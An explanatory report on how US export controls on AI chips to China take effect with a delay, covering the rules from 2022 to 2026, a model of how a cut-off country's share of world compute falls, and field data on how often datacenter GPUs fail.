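# Chip depreciation, stockpiling and the delayed effect of AI chip export controls

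## What chip export controls restrict and what they leave in place

Export controls on AI chips require a government licence to ship certain processors to certain countries. The United States has had the most extensive controls since October 2022, with China as the main target and Chinese military use of AI as the main stated concern. Because the controls apply to shipments, processors that lawfully reached a Chinese data centre before a rule took effect stay there and keep working. A ban therefore limits how fast China's computing power can grow without immediately reducing it, and the gap with the rest of the world opens over years.

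### Accelerators and how to count them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does them in small batches. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and the Chinese company Huawei makes a line called Ascend.

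Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers repeatedly to improve its output. Inference, or running the model, means applying the finished numbers to each new request. Both take more computing power as models grow, so a developer with more accelerators can train a larger model, run more experiments or serve more users. Better methods can make up for some missing chips, but how many is disputed.

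Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak of 624 trillion, so it counts as 0.32 H100e. The 8-bit number format is coarse but sufficient for much AI work.

The conversion leaves out memory. An accelerator combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, and a fast die often sits idle waiting for data. Nvidia's H200 has the same logic speed as the H100 and much better memory, yet the conversion counts the two chips as equal. The error matters most for inference, where memory is often the bottleneck.

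A country's compute stock is the total computing power of its accelerators in service, and its stock share is that total as a percentage of the world's. Its flow share is its percentage of the computing power newly installed worldwide over a given period. An export control cuts the flow share at once, but the stock share changes only as the rest of the world adds chips or the country loses them. This delay matters for a takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, in most accounts because AI does much of the AI research. A country would enter a takeoff with the stock it had at the time, regardless of how much it bought that year.

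### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued the first control on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule created a new category for high-performance chips and required a licence to export them to China, re-export them there from a third country, or transfer them between parties inside China. BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. Since factories outside the United States make most advanced chips, BIS also claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made chips produced with American technology, software or tools. The chip provisions took effect on 21 October.

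BIS restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 and H100 met both criteria. Nvidia then sold China two variants, the A800 and H800, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. The Wire China reported that the H800 performed as well as the H100, and that the Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month but took a year to correct it.

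*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force from 17 November 2023, corrected this by replacing the transfer-rate test with two new measures. Total processing performance is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, so the H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip fell into the top tier if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered weaker chips, which exporters could still ship under a licence exception after notifying BIS.

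BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, after reports that Chinese companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres abroad. The new rules restricted the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20, which scores about 2,370 at a density near 2.9. The lower tier began at 2,400 for a chip of that density, so the H20 was below the threshold by little more than one percent.

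In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed high-bandwidth memory under export control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), with compliance due by 31 December. The rule targeted the memory that Chinese firms need to build their own accelerators and blocked no additional Nvidia models. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, it covers American memory and foreign memory that falls under the US jurisdiction rules, with an exception for some shipments involving US-owned or allied-owned companies in the restricted countries.

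In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly, without publishing a rule, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule had given BIS the power to impose a licence requirement by individual notice on that ground. The notice described the chips it covered by their memory and link speeds. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Measuring the three-month stoppage in H100e understates its effect on inference, because the H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e but has faster memory than the H100.

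A larger reopening began on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026. Under the rule, BIS reviews license applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A score of 21,000 corresponds to 1.33 H100e, so the limit is above the score of every chip that BIS banned in 2022.

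The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, that the order will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users, and that the Chinese buyer screens its own users. A laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. Only exports from the United States qualify, so re-exports from third countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial.

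The table sets the main Nvidia chips beside the dates. The speeds are Nvidia's published peak figures, and the conversions follow from them.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | Status for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 0.32 | Stopped October 2022 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | Stopped October 2022 |
| A800 | 624 | 0.32 | Stopped by the October 2023 rule |
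| H800 | 1,979 | 1.00 | Stopped by the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | Stopped April 2025, reopened from July 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | Licences case by case from January 2026 |

There is therefore no single date on which the United States cut China off. Companies could legally sell China the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed, until autumn 2023. Chips with that speed became eligible for licences again a little over two years later.

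### Chips already delivered

All of these rules apply only when an item is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Bureau of Industry and Security lawyers define a transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. In their example, a chip-making machine goes into a Chinese warehouse and later moves to the factory that was always its intended user. That move is not a transfer and needs no licence. Likewise, a company that bought H800 accelerators in mid-2023 and still trains models on them in 2026 has not exported, re-exported or transferred them, and the rules don't require it to switch them off or return them. Such chips are called grandfathered.

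Grandfathering has legal limits. If the company sells its H800s to another Chinese firm, the end user changes, and the sale needs an American licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presumably refuse. A change of end use can also require a licence. BIS barred transfers for use in a supercomputer in China, which it defined as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion double-precision operations per second (or 200 quadrillion in single precision) within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. On Nvidia's figures, about 3,000 H100s reach that speed. Under a literal reading of the rule, an owner who gathers scattered chips into one large, dense cluster might therefore need a licence for equipment it already has. It is unclear how Washington would detect such a change inside a Chinese company, so when estimating a country's compute stock it is safer to assume that delivered chips remain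 available to someone there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also let earlier permissions stand. In its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), published three weeks after the first controls, it confirmed that licences granted before the rule stayed valid until they expired, unless it acted against a particular licence. The 2022 rule also left room for repairs and software updates to lawfully exported equipment. BIS did try to limit how much was grandfathered by acting quickly. It defended the short notice in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

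The most direct official wording on continued use is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, which concerns Chinese companies outside China. It confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm's data centre is. It adds that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the regulations need not stop using, storing or servicing such chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". BIS can therefore change course, and the assurance covers only the effect of this document. Even so, BIS tightened the rule on new supply here without using the guidance to stop operators from running chips they already had.

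### The delayed-effect claim

The argument that controls work with a delay gained wide attention in January 2025. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had reported in December that it trained a model on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, and in January the low price of its reasoning model, R1, helped set off a fall in technology shares. Many commentators asked whether the controls had failed. In *The Rise of DeepSeek*, a commentary for the think tank RAND, Lennart Heim (2025) replied that it was too early to judge. He argued that controls take effect late because data centres that China filled before the restrictions keep running. On this view, controls start to constrain a company when it wants to replace its machines or build a much larger cluster.

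The argument that export controls take effect with a delay is sound in the case of DeepSeek, because a model trained in 2024 on chips bought in 2023 is weak evidence about the effect of a ban on buying more. But a defender of the controls could explain any Chinese success the same way, in 2025 or in 2030. The claim can be tested only once someone specifies how long the delay is. That depends on how fast delivered chips fail or lose their usefulness, how many the buyers had, how many still arrive, and how quickly everyone else adds computing capacity.

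A second commentary, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which The Wire China first published on 5 February, put more weight on the design of the early rules. Had the Commerce Department closed the H800 loophole sooner, The Wire China piece argued, DeepSeek would have struggled more, since it would have had to train on H20s with 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. (The figure of 0.15 H100e is the same ratio turned round.)

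The loophole that allowed H800 sales also made the export controls slower to take effect. Every H800 delivered before the ban took effect on 17 November 2023 was grandfathered, and the loophole pushed back the start of the delay. When Heim wrote, the controls had been in force for 27 months counted from October 2022, but only 14 months counted from the H800 ban.

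## How a country's share of world compute falls after a cut-off

Tracking the chips that enter and leave the country's compute stock and the world's gives a rough estimate of the delay. It also shows how much of the decline in the country's share comes from its chips wearing out and how much comes from growth in other countries.

### The share equation

Call the world's compute stock W and the country's stock C, so that the stock share is s = C/W. The world installs new compute at a rate of I per year, and the country's flow share is φ. Suppose for now that the world and the country lose the same fraction of their stock each year, δ, as chips fail or owners retire them. Then the two stocks change like this:

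dW/dt = I − δW

dC/dt = φI − δC

The percentage growth of a ratio is the growth of its top minus the growth of its bottom. The country's stock grows at φI/C − δ and the world's at I/W − δ. Subtracting the second from the first cancels δ, and multiplying the remainder by s gives:

ds/dt = (I/W) × (φ − s)

The turnover rate, k = I/W, is a year's installations divided by the existing stock. The world's stock grows at a net rate of g = I/W − δ, so k also equals g + δ.

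According to this equation, a country's share of the stock moves towards its share of new installations, and it moves faster when the two are further apart. If a country has 15% of the stock and gets 3% of new installations, its share of the stock falls towards 3%. If it kept getting 15% of new installations, its share would stay at 15% no matter how fast chips broke, because losses would shrink its stock and the world's by the same proportion. Losses affect the share only indirectly. The more chips the world loses, the more it must install to reach a given net growth, and the cut-off country gets few of the replacements.

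If the flow share drops once and then stays constant, the solution is:

s(t) = φ + (s₀ − φ) × e^(−kt)

Here s₀ is the share on the day of the cut-off and t is the number of years since. If the flow share keeps changing, the stock share is an average of all past flow shares, with weights that fade at the turnover rate k. When k is about 1, the last year gets nearly two thirds of the weight and the last two years get about 87%. The average lag is 1/k, or roughly one year.

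When the loss rates differ, δ no longer cancels and the equation gains a term:

ds/dt = k × (φ − s) + (δ_world − δ_country) × s

The turnover rate k still uses the world's loss rate. A country loses share faster if its chips fail faster than everyone else's, and more slowly if it keeps old machines running longer. For a country that gets no new chips, the two terms combine into a decline at the rate g + δ_country, because the world's stock grows at g while the country's stock shrinks at δ_country.

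### A worked example

A hypothetical country holds 15% of world compute when a ban starts and afterwards gets 3% of newly installed compute through smuggling, licensed sales and its own factories. These are round numbers, not estimates for China. World compute grows 2.5× a year, close to the recent pace. The equation uses continuous rates, so this growth enters as 0.92, the natural logarithm of 2.5. Every country loses chips at a continuous rate of 0.10 a year, which leaves about 90.5% of them after a year.

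The turnover rate is then 0.92 + 0.10 = 1.02. The country's share starts 12 percentage points above its new flow share of 3%, and each year that gap shrinks to 36% of its previous size (e^−1.02). After one year the share is 3 + 12 × 0.36, or about 7.3%. After two years it is 4.6%, and after three years 3.6%.

Growth accounts for nine tenths of that turnover rate. If the world's stock stopped growing and new chips only replaced the 10% lost each year, the rate would drop to 0.10. The share of a grandfathered stock with no new arrivals would then take about seven years to halve, compared with eight months at 2.5× growth. In the table below, the halving times are for such a stock, and the shares are for the country that still gets 3% of new installations.

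| World growth per year | Turnover rate k | Halving time, no new chips | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 6.9 years | 13.9% | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| 2× | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 8.4% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| 2.5× | 1.02 | 8.2 months | 7.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 3.3× | 1.29 | 6.4 months | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

The country's own loss rate affects its share much less than world growth does. If the world loses chips at 0.10 a year but the country loses them at 0.30 because it can't get spare parts, its share after three years is 2.8% instead of 3.6%. If careful maintenance brings its losses down to 0.05, the share is 3.8%. A sixfold difference in loss rates therefore changes the share by one percentage point, while the difference between no growth and 2.5× growth changes it by more than eight.

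### How fast the world adds compute

The forecast depends mostly on the estimated growth rate of world compute, and that estimate has come down. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, found that quarterly additions to world computing capacity had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. They grew roughly 6× in 2023, led by Nvidia's H100, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

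The October figure replaces Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7× to 4.1×). The earlier estimate came from fitting a single exponential trend to quarterly chip sales, so the 2023 surge raised it. In that sales data, Nvidia and Google chips total about 90,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 (Google's figure covers only part of the quarter) and about 530,000 a year later, a sixfold rise. Growth since then has been less than half as fast.

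Growth may still be slowing. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

These estimates describe growth in new installations, while g in the equation is the growth of the stock. The two are equal once installations have grown at a steady rate for several years. After a surge, the stock grows faster for a while because new installations are large relative to the old stock. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7×, and chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of that year. That implies a stock of roughly 7 million at the start of 2025 and 13 million added during the year. If additions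 grow 2.5× in 2026 and no chips fail, the stock reaches about 53 million, which is growth of 2.7×. The following year, the stock's growth falls to 2.6×. The worked example therefore slightly understates the current rate of dilution.

The decline is faster when compute is measured by capacity for "agentic inference", which means running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed growth over a year of 2.6× in computing capacity and 4.6× in agentic inference capacity, a measure that also takes memory and the links between chips into account. If the second figure describes the whole installed base, a grandfathered stock's share of inference capacity halves in about five months, and counting in H100e overstates how competitive old chips are for this kind of work.

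Growth could also fall well below 2.5×. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 2× to 3× in 2026, based on spending that rises about 70% a year and chips that give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. But spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and may not keep growing at that pace. If it levelled off, only the 30% gain would remain, and the turnover rate would fall from 1.02 to about 0.66 after one year and 0.53 after two. A grandfathered share would then need 16 months to halve, twice as long as now. An investment slump outside the controlled country would weaken a ban more than a large increase in the lifespan of the country's chips would.

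Installation time delays dilution further. The 20 million H100e is a sales figure, and new chips can wait months before they go online. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. A cut-off country has few chips still waiting for installation, so its share of working compute is higher than its share of sales. A country with one million H100e in service would have 5% of the compute sold, but between 6% and 8% of the compute in use.

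This kind of dilution has already happened to one generation of chips. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of all Nvidia chips in service, by generation, from known data centres and the company's revenue. The Ampere generation, which includes the A100, made up 82% of the total in the second quarter of 2023. Newer chips then took over the market, leaving Ampere in roughly the position of a country cut off from new supply. By the end of 2024 its share was 21%, although its computing power had fallen by only about 7%. The 7% is based on an assumed chip lifespan rather than a count of failures. But the total grew about 3.6× in those eighteen months, so dilution would have accounted for most of the decline in Ampere's share even if half the Ampere chips had failed.

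### When the share shrinks most

The country's share of the stock falls at a rate of k × (s − φ), so it falls fastest when it is furthest above the flow share. After a clean cut-off, that is on the first day. In the worked example, the share starts falling at about 12 percentage points a year, and it loses 7.7 points in the first year, 2.8 in the second and 1.0 in the third. In the model, the stock share therefore falls fastest at the start unless something holds up the flow share after the ban. This is the opposite of what advocates of patience sometimes suggest, which is that controls start slowly and have more effect later.

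Some kinds of stockpile can delay the fall. Finished chips that a country buys and installs before the ban raise its starting share, and the extra share then decays like the rest. Doubling the gap between the starting share and the country's share of new chips after the ban delays the fall by one halving time, or about eight months if world compute grows 2.5× a year.

A country that has stockpiled logic dies and high-bandwidth memory can keep assembling accelerators after the ban. If these components keep its share of new compute at 10% for two years, and that share drops to 3% when they run out, its share of total world compute goes from 15% to 11.8%, 10.7%, 5.8% and 4.0% at yearly intervals. The decline has almost stopped by the end of the second year, so an observer could easily conclude that the ban has failed just before the steepest fall, in the third year.

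Such a plateau takes an enormous stockpile, though. World installations grow 2.5× a year, so the country must assemble 2.5 times as many chips in the second year as in the first to keep a 10% flow share. Holding that share for two years, rather than 3%, takes about 2.7 times as much compute as the country had in service when the ban began. If it instead used its stored components at a constant number of chips a year, again starting from a 10% flow share, its stock share would fall from 15% to 10.1%, 6.6% and 4.8% in successive years, with the steepest drop in the first year, as in a clean cut-off. A delayed sharp fall therefore requires both a very large stockpile and assembly that keeps speeding up until the stockpile runs out.

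A loophole, such as the one that allowed H800 sales, has the same effect as a stockpile that never runs low, because it keeps up the country's share of new compute for as long as it stays open.

Fast turnover also means that a country's share recovers quickly after a reopening. If the example country regains a 15% flow share after two years at 3%, its stock share climbs from 4.6% to about 11% within twelve months. Most of the ban's effect on the share disappears in that year because the chips installed during it make up more than half of the world's chips.

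### Percentage points, proportions and the absolute gap

A ban can seem to work early or late, depending on the measure. The table follows the clean cut-off from the worked example, with the world's stock set to 100 on the day of the ban. The last column shows how much less compute the country has than if it had kept its 15% share.

| Years after ban | Share | Points lost in the year | Proportion lost in the year | Country's stock | Shortfall |
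|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | – | – | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.7 | 51% | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 2.8 | 38% | 29 | 65 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 1.0 | 22% | 56 | 179 |

Nearly two thirds of the fall in share, measured in percentage points, happens in the first year. The proportional loss also shrinks each year, because the country still gets 3% of new compute and its share can't fall below that level. With no new chips at all, the share would fall by the same 64% every year. The shortfall, by contrast, grows every year and is largest at the end, when the share has almost stopped falling.

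The country's own stock of compute rises throughout, because even 3% of a fast-growing flow of new chips is more than it loses through failures. After three years it has almost four times the compute it started with. It is therefore better off than on the day of the ban for a task of fixed size, such as training a model as good as today's or running a military system. It is much worse off for anything that depends on keeping up with the rest of the world, which had 5.7 times as much compute as the country at the start and has 27 times as much after three years.

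The difference between a country's share of world compute and its absolute stock matters to the argument about DeepSeek. Heim said 14 months after the H800 ban that it was too early to judge. In the model, a clean cut-off moves the share about 70% of the way to its new level in that time, so it was not too early to judge the effect on the share. But DeepSeek needed a certain number of working chips to train its model, not a particular share of world compute. Heim's point holds for the absolute stock, which declines over the lifetime of the chips rather than within months.

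### Steady losses and retirement at a fixed age

The calculation so far assumes that chips are lost at a constant rate, as if a new chip were as likely to fail as an old one. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI automation could affect investment and output, uses the same simplification. Each year, the model's compute stock gains the amount invested multiplied by the computing power per dollar, and loses a constant fraction δ_Q. The paper cites estimates of around 30% for δ_Q, much higher than the model's default of 6.5% for ordinary machinery and buildings. If every country loses 30% of its compute each year, the shares in the worked example are 6.6%, 4.1% and 3.3% after one, two and three years, each less than a percentage point below the result for a 10% loss rate.

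The 30% combines physical wear with obsolescence, but these affect a cut-off country differently. Owners retire working chips when better ones are available to replace them, so a country that can't buy better chips has less reason to retire its old ones. Its losses could then be closer to 0.10 while the rest of the world loses 0.30, and the extra term in the share equation works in its favour. The example shares become 7.7%, 5.1% and 4.1%. Obsolescence need not reduce the cut-off country's computing power, even though it leads other countries to replace their chips sooner.

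In *GATE*, hardware improvements reach only new chips, but better software makes the entire stock more productive. The paper cites studies in which the computation needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, the effective compute of a stock that gets no new chips and loses 30% a year still grows by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 a year. If everyone has the same software, the country's share of the world's effective compute falls at the same rate as its hardware share. If its software is half as efficient as the world average, its effective share is about half its hardware share.

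The constant loss rate is least realistic for a country that no longer buys chips. At the opposite extreme, every chip would work perfectly for four years and then stop. If installations grow 2.5× a year, only about 2.6% of all compute ever installed is more than four years old, and the world loses about 2.4% of its stock each year. If a cut-off country's purchases grew at the same pace before the ban, its stock has the same mix of ages, with about 62% less than a year old on the day of the ban. Those chips all stop working in the fourth year after the ban.

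| Years after ban | Stock left, losing 10% a year | Losing 30% a year | All chips last exactly four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 96% |
| 2 | 82% | 55% | 86% |
| 3 | 74% | 41% | 62% |
| 4 | 67% | 30% | 0% |

The loss rates in the second and third columns are continuous, so the country loses slightly less than 10% or 30% of its stock in the first year. If chips have a fixed lifetime, the country does better for the first two years than it would under steady 10% losses, but then its stock collapses over a short period. Its loss rate ends up far above the world's, even though its chips are identical to everyone else's, because its stock is older on average.

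The collapse of the country's stock under a fixed chip lifetime hardly affects its share of world compute if the world stock keeps growing. After three years without new chips, a 15% share falls to 0.6% under the fixed lifetime and 0.7% under steady 10% losses. The collapse matters a great deal for how much compute the country can still run by itself, and for its share if the world stock stops growing. With a constant world stock and evenly spread chip ages, a four-year lifetime would remove a quarter of the original stock each year, leaving none after four years.

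Chip lifetimes vary, which spreads out the fall. Epoch AI's reconstruction of Nvidia's installed base assumed that lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About two thirds of a batch of chips would then retire between three and a half and six and a half years after installation, so most of the fall would take about three years rather than happening all at once. When Epoch AI tried means of three and nine years instead, the estimated growth of the installed base stayed at 2.3× a year (measured from 2019). The estimated total fell by about a quarter with the three-year mean and barely changed with the nine-year one.

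Results like these explain why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database leaves out retirements. Even if no chips were ever retired, the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's stock, or 84% of it at 2.5× annual growth. Retirements can reasonably be ignored for the world as a whole, but not for a country under a ban, which has few recent shipments to replace its ageing chips.

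## How fast accelerators break down

The 10% yearly loss in the worked example was an assumption. Data from large computing centres suggest that accelerators physically fail at a lower rate, at least in their first six years. Much more pessimistic figures also circulate. The most prominent are a failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from a count of interrupted computing jobs, and a lifespan of one to three years, which comes from an anonymous source. Nearly all public data concern Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of accelerator that includes the A100 and H100.

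### What fails

Heat, cosmic rays, manufacturing defects and wear can corrupt bits in a chip's high-bandwidth memory. Built-in error correction repairs a single wrong bit immediately. When two bits go wrong together, the A100 and H100 mark the damaged row and, at the next reset, replace it with one of 512 spare rows. This repair fails once the spares run out, and operators replace a GPU that keeps reporting the fault.

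The best evidence on memory comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 there averaged one uncorrectable memory error about every ten years of operation, and an A100 one about every 32 years. Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory, since its error rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. The counts were small, with 24 errors on the H100s and 34 on the A100s.

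A GPU's connections can fail too. Nvidia's NVLink joins the GPUs inside a server, and a slower bus joins each GPU to the rest of the machine. Chips, circuit boards and solder expand by different amounts as they heat up, so repeated heating and cooling can loosen a contact or crack a joint until the server can no longer detect the GPU. The fault is often outside the GPU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training a recent model, traces most NVLink faults to the switches that route data between GPUs. An operator can replace a switch and keep the GPUs.

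Power failures can stop every chip in a data centre without destroying any, and the Beam developers' whole fleet went down this way several times. A failed component on the circuit board that powers the chip is more serious, because it disables a GPU whose logic die and memory still work. Poor cooling speeds up most kinds of damage, and it slows chips down before it destroys them. While Meta was training Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

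### Early, steady and late failures

Engineers describe the failure rate of hardware over time as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high because some units leave the factory with defects, settles at a low level where failures are mostly random, and rises again as the remaining units wear out.

Delta's records show the first part of this curve. While the operators were still testing the machine and replacing bad hardware, a critical GPU error occurred somewhere in the system every 0.15 hours. Once regular service began, the interval rose to 1.4 hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025), an earlier version of the study, traced most of the serious memory faults to the testing phase and to at most ten of 848 GPUs. A single defective GPU caused 99% of the 38,905 errors of one type.

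The A100s then ran in regular service for 895 days, until the records ended, with no clear upward trend in their error rate. The study therefore contains no sign of wear-out, but less than two and a half years is too short a time to expect any.

A country under a ban should lose few chips in the first years after the cut-off, because its grandfathered chips have mostly got past their early failures. The risk of bunched losses, as in the fixed-lifetime calculation, begins only with wear-out.

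### Interruptions and dead chips

Training a large model uses thousands of GPUs working together on one calculation, and a fault in any of them usually stops the job. The software then resumes from the last saved state, often with a spare server replacing the faulty one. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimated that a Meta cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose 29% of its GPUs a year.

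Most failures do not cause a permanent loss of hardware. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024), a study of Meta's machines, separates transient hardware errors, such as a flipped bit or a link that briefly drops out, from permanent ones that need repair or replacement by the vendor. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, calls a failure fatal if the hardware needs a reset, repair or replacement before anyone can use it again. That definition includes some failures that a reset can fix, with no hardware lost.

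The share of failures that are harmless varies widely between systems, so a figure from one cluster cannot safely be applied to another. *Leto* reports that a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

Interruptions take a roughly constant share of a cluster's working time. Delta's GPU servers were unavailable for nine to ten minutes a day, or about 0.6% of the time, and a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs lost 3–5% of its time. Salpekar and colleagues calculated that at 100,000 GPUs, ordinary recovery methods would leave only 44% of the time for training. Their own method raised that to 80%. Chips that fail permanently cause a smaller loss in any one year, but those losses add up over time.

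### What the field studies counted

Delta is one of the few systems with a published count of replaced chips. In 895 days, its operators replaced four of the 448 A100s, all because they would no longer start. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors in the same period, about 3,700 for each chip replaced. The operators also replaced two of the 608 H100s in 146 days, both after memory faults.

These replacements amount to 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s per year. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's chips also ran under mild conditions. Liquid cooling kept them at about 40°C on average, and the A100s were busy only 51% of the time and the H100s 41%. The H100s came in a package with an Nvidia processor, so failure rates may differ in standard H100 servers.

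Older hardware did about as well in a much smaller test. In *DumpsterCluster* (2026), engineers ran 128 second-hand V100s, the generation before the A100, for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart of the software or the server. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper divides these eight failures by the 128 GPUs to get a device failure rate of 6.25%. The failure rate for the GPUs alone was 0.8%, although the engineers had weeded out weak units beforehand. This suggests that a server's other parts can fail before its accelerators, which matters for a country that can't easily buy spares.

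Meta's studies cover far more chips, but they count job failures. Kokolis and colleagues followed two research clusters with 24,000 A100s for 11 months. They recorded 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller one. The rate on the larger cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 over the year, mostly for reasons unrelated to ageing chips, such as a driver bug, a new health check and a few bad network links. Meta also found 40 servers that kept causing failures, between 1% and 2% of each cluster, and attributed 28% of the diagnosed cases to the GPU.

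The study does not report how many GPUs were discarded. Operators swapped GPUs on the larger cluster about three times as often as on the smaller one, and Kokolis and colleagues suspected that heavier workloads were the reason. If heavier workloads triple the replacement rate, Delta's 0.4–0.8% becomes roughly 1–2.5% for a busy AI data centre.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 419 were unplanned, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. An earlier Meta run on 992 A100s needed more than 105 restarts in about 60 days, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults.

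The table puts these counts on a common scale, assuming eight GPUs per server for clusters whose failures were reported by server. Meta's researchers counted only faults that interrupted jobs, while the Delta figures include every critical error in the logs. A dash means the study did not count replaced chips.

| System | GPUs | Period | Errors or interruptions per GPU per year | GPUs replaced per year |
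|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | 448 | 895 days | 13.5 | 0.4% |
| Delta, H100 | 608 | 146 days | 7.5 | 0.8% |
| Second-hand V100s | 128 | 1 year | 0.45 | 0.8% |
| Meta research, larger cluster (A100) | 16,000 | 11 months | 0.30 | – |
| Meta research, smaller cluster (A100) | 8,000 | 11 months | 0.11 | – |
| Meta, early large run (A100) | 992 | 60 days | 0.64 | – |
| Meta, Llama 3 (H100) | 16,384 | 54 days | 0.17 | – |
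| Meta, 32,000-GPU run | 32,000 | – | 0.10 | – |

Comparable counts for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not seem to be public. Recent reports list the kinds of fault but not how often chips break down. The Beam developers, for instance, published the share of their failures in each category and stated that these shares do not measure how often failures occur.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

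In December 2025, AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* attributed a 9% annual failure rate to a Meta study of its Llama model. Meta had reported interruptions, but the 9% appears to come from a calculation by Anton Shilov, a journalist at the technology site Tom's Hardware. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, he wrote that if GPUs and their memory kept failing at the rate Meta had seen, about 9% would fail in a year and 27% in three years.

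The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Shilov cited 148 interruptions from GPU faults, including NVLink faults, and 72 from memory faults. Together these make 220 in 54 days, or 1.34% of 16,384 chips. Multiplying by 365/54 gives 9.1% a year. (The article also says that the 148 were 30.1% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, but they would be 35%. If the percentage is the correct number, the yearly rate is 8.2%.)

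The 9% is a rate of permanent failure only if each of the 220 interruptions destroyed a different chip. That assumption can be far off. In Meta's later run on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted data or numerical errors to just seven servers, an average of about five per server. The H100s at Delta had 1,821 critical errors but only two replacements.

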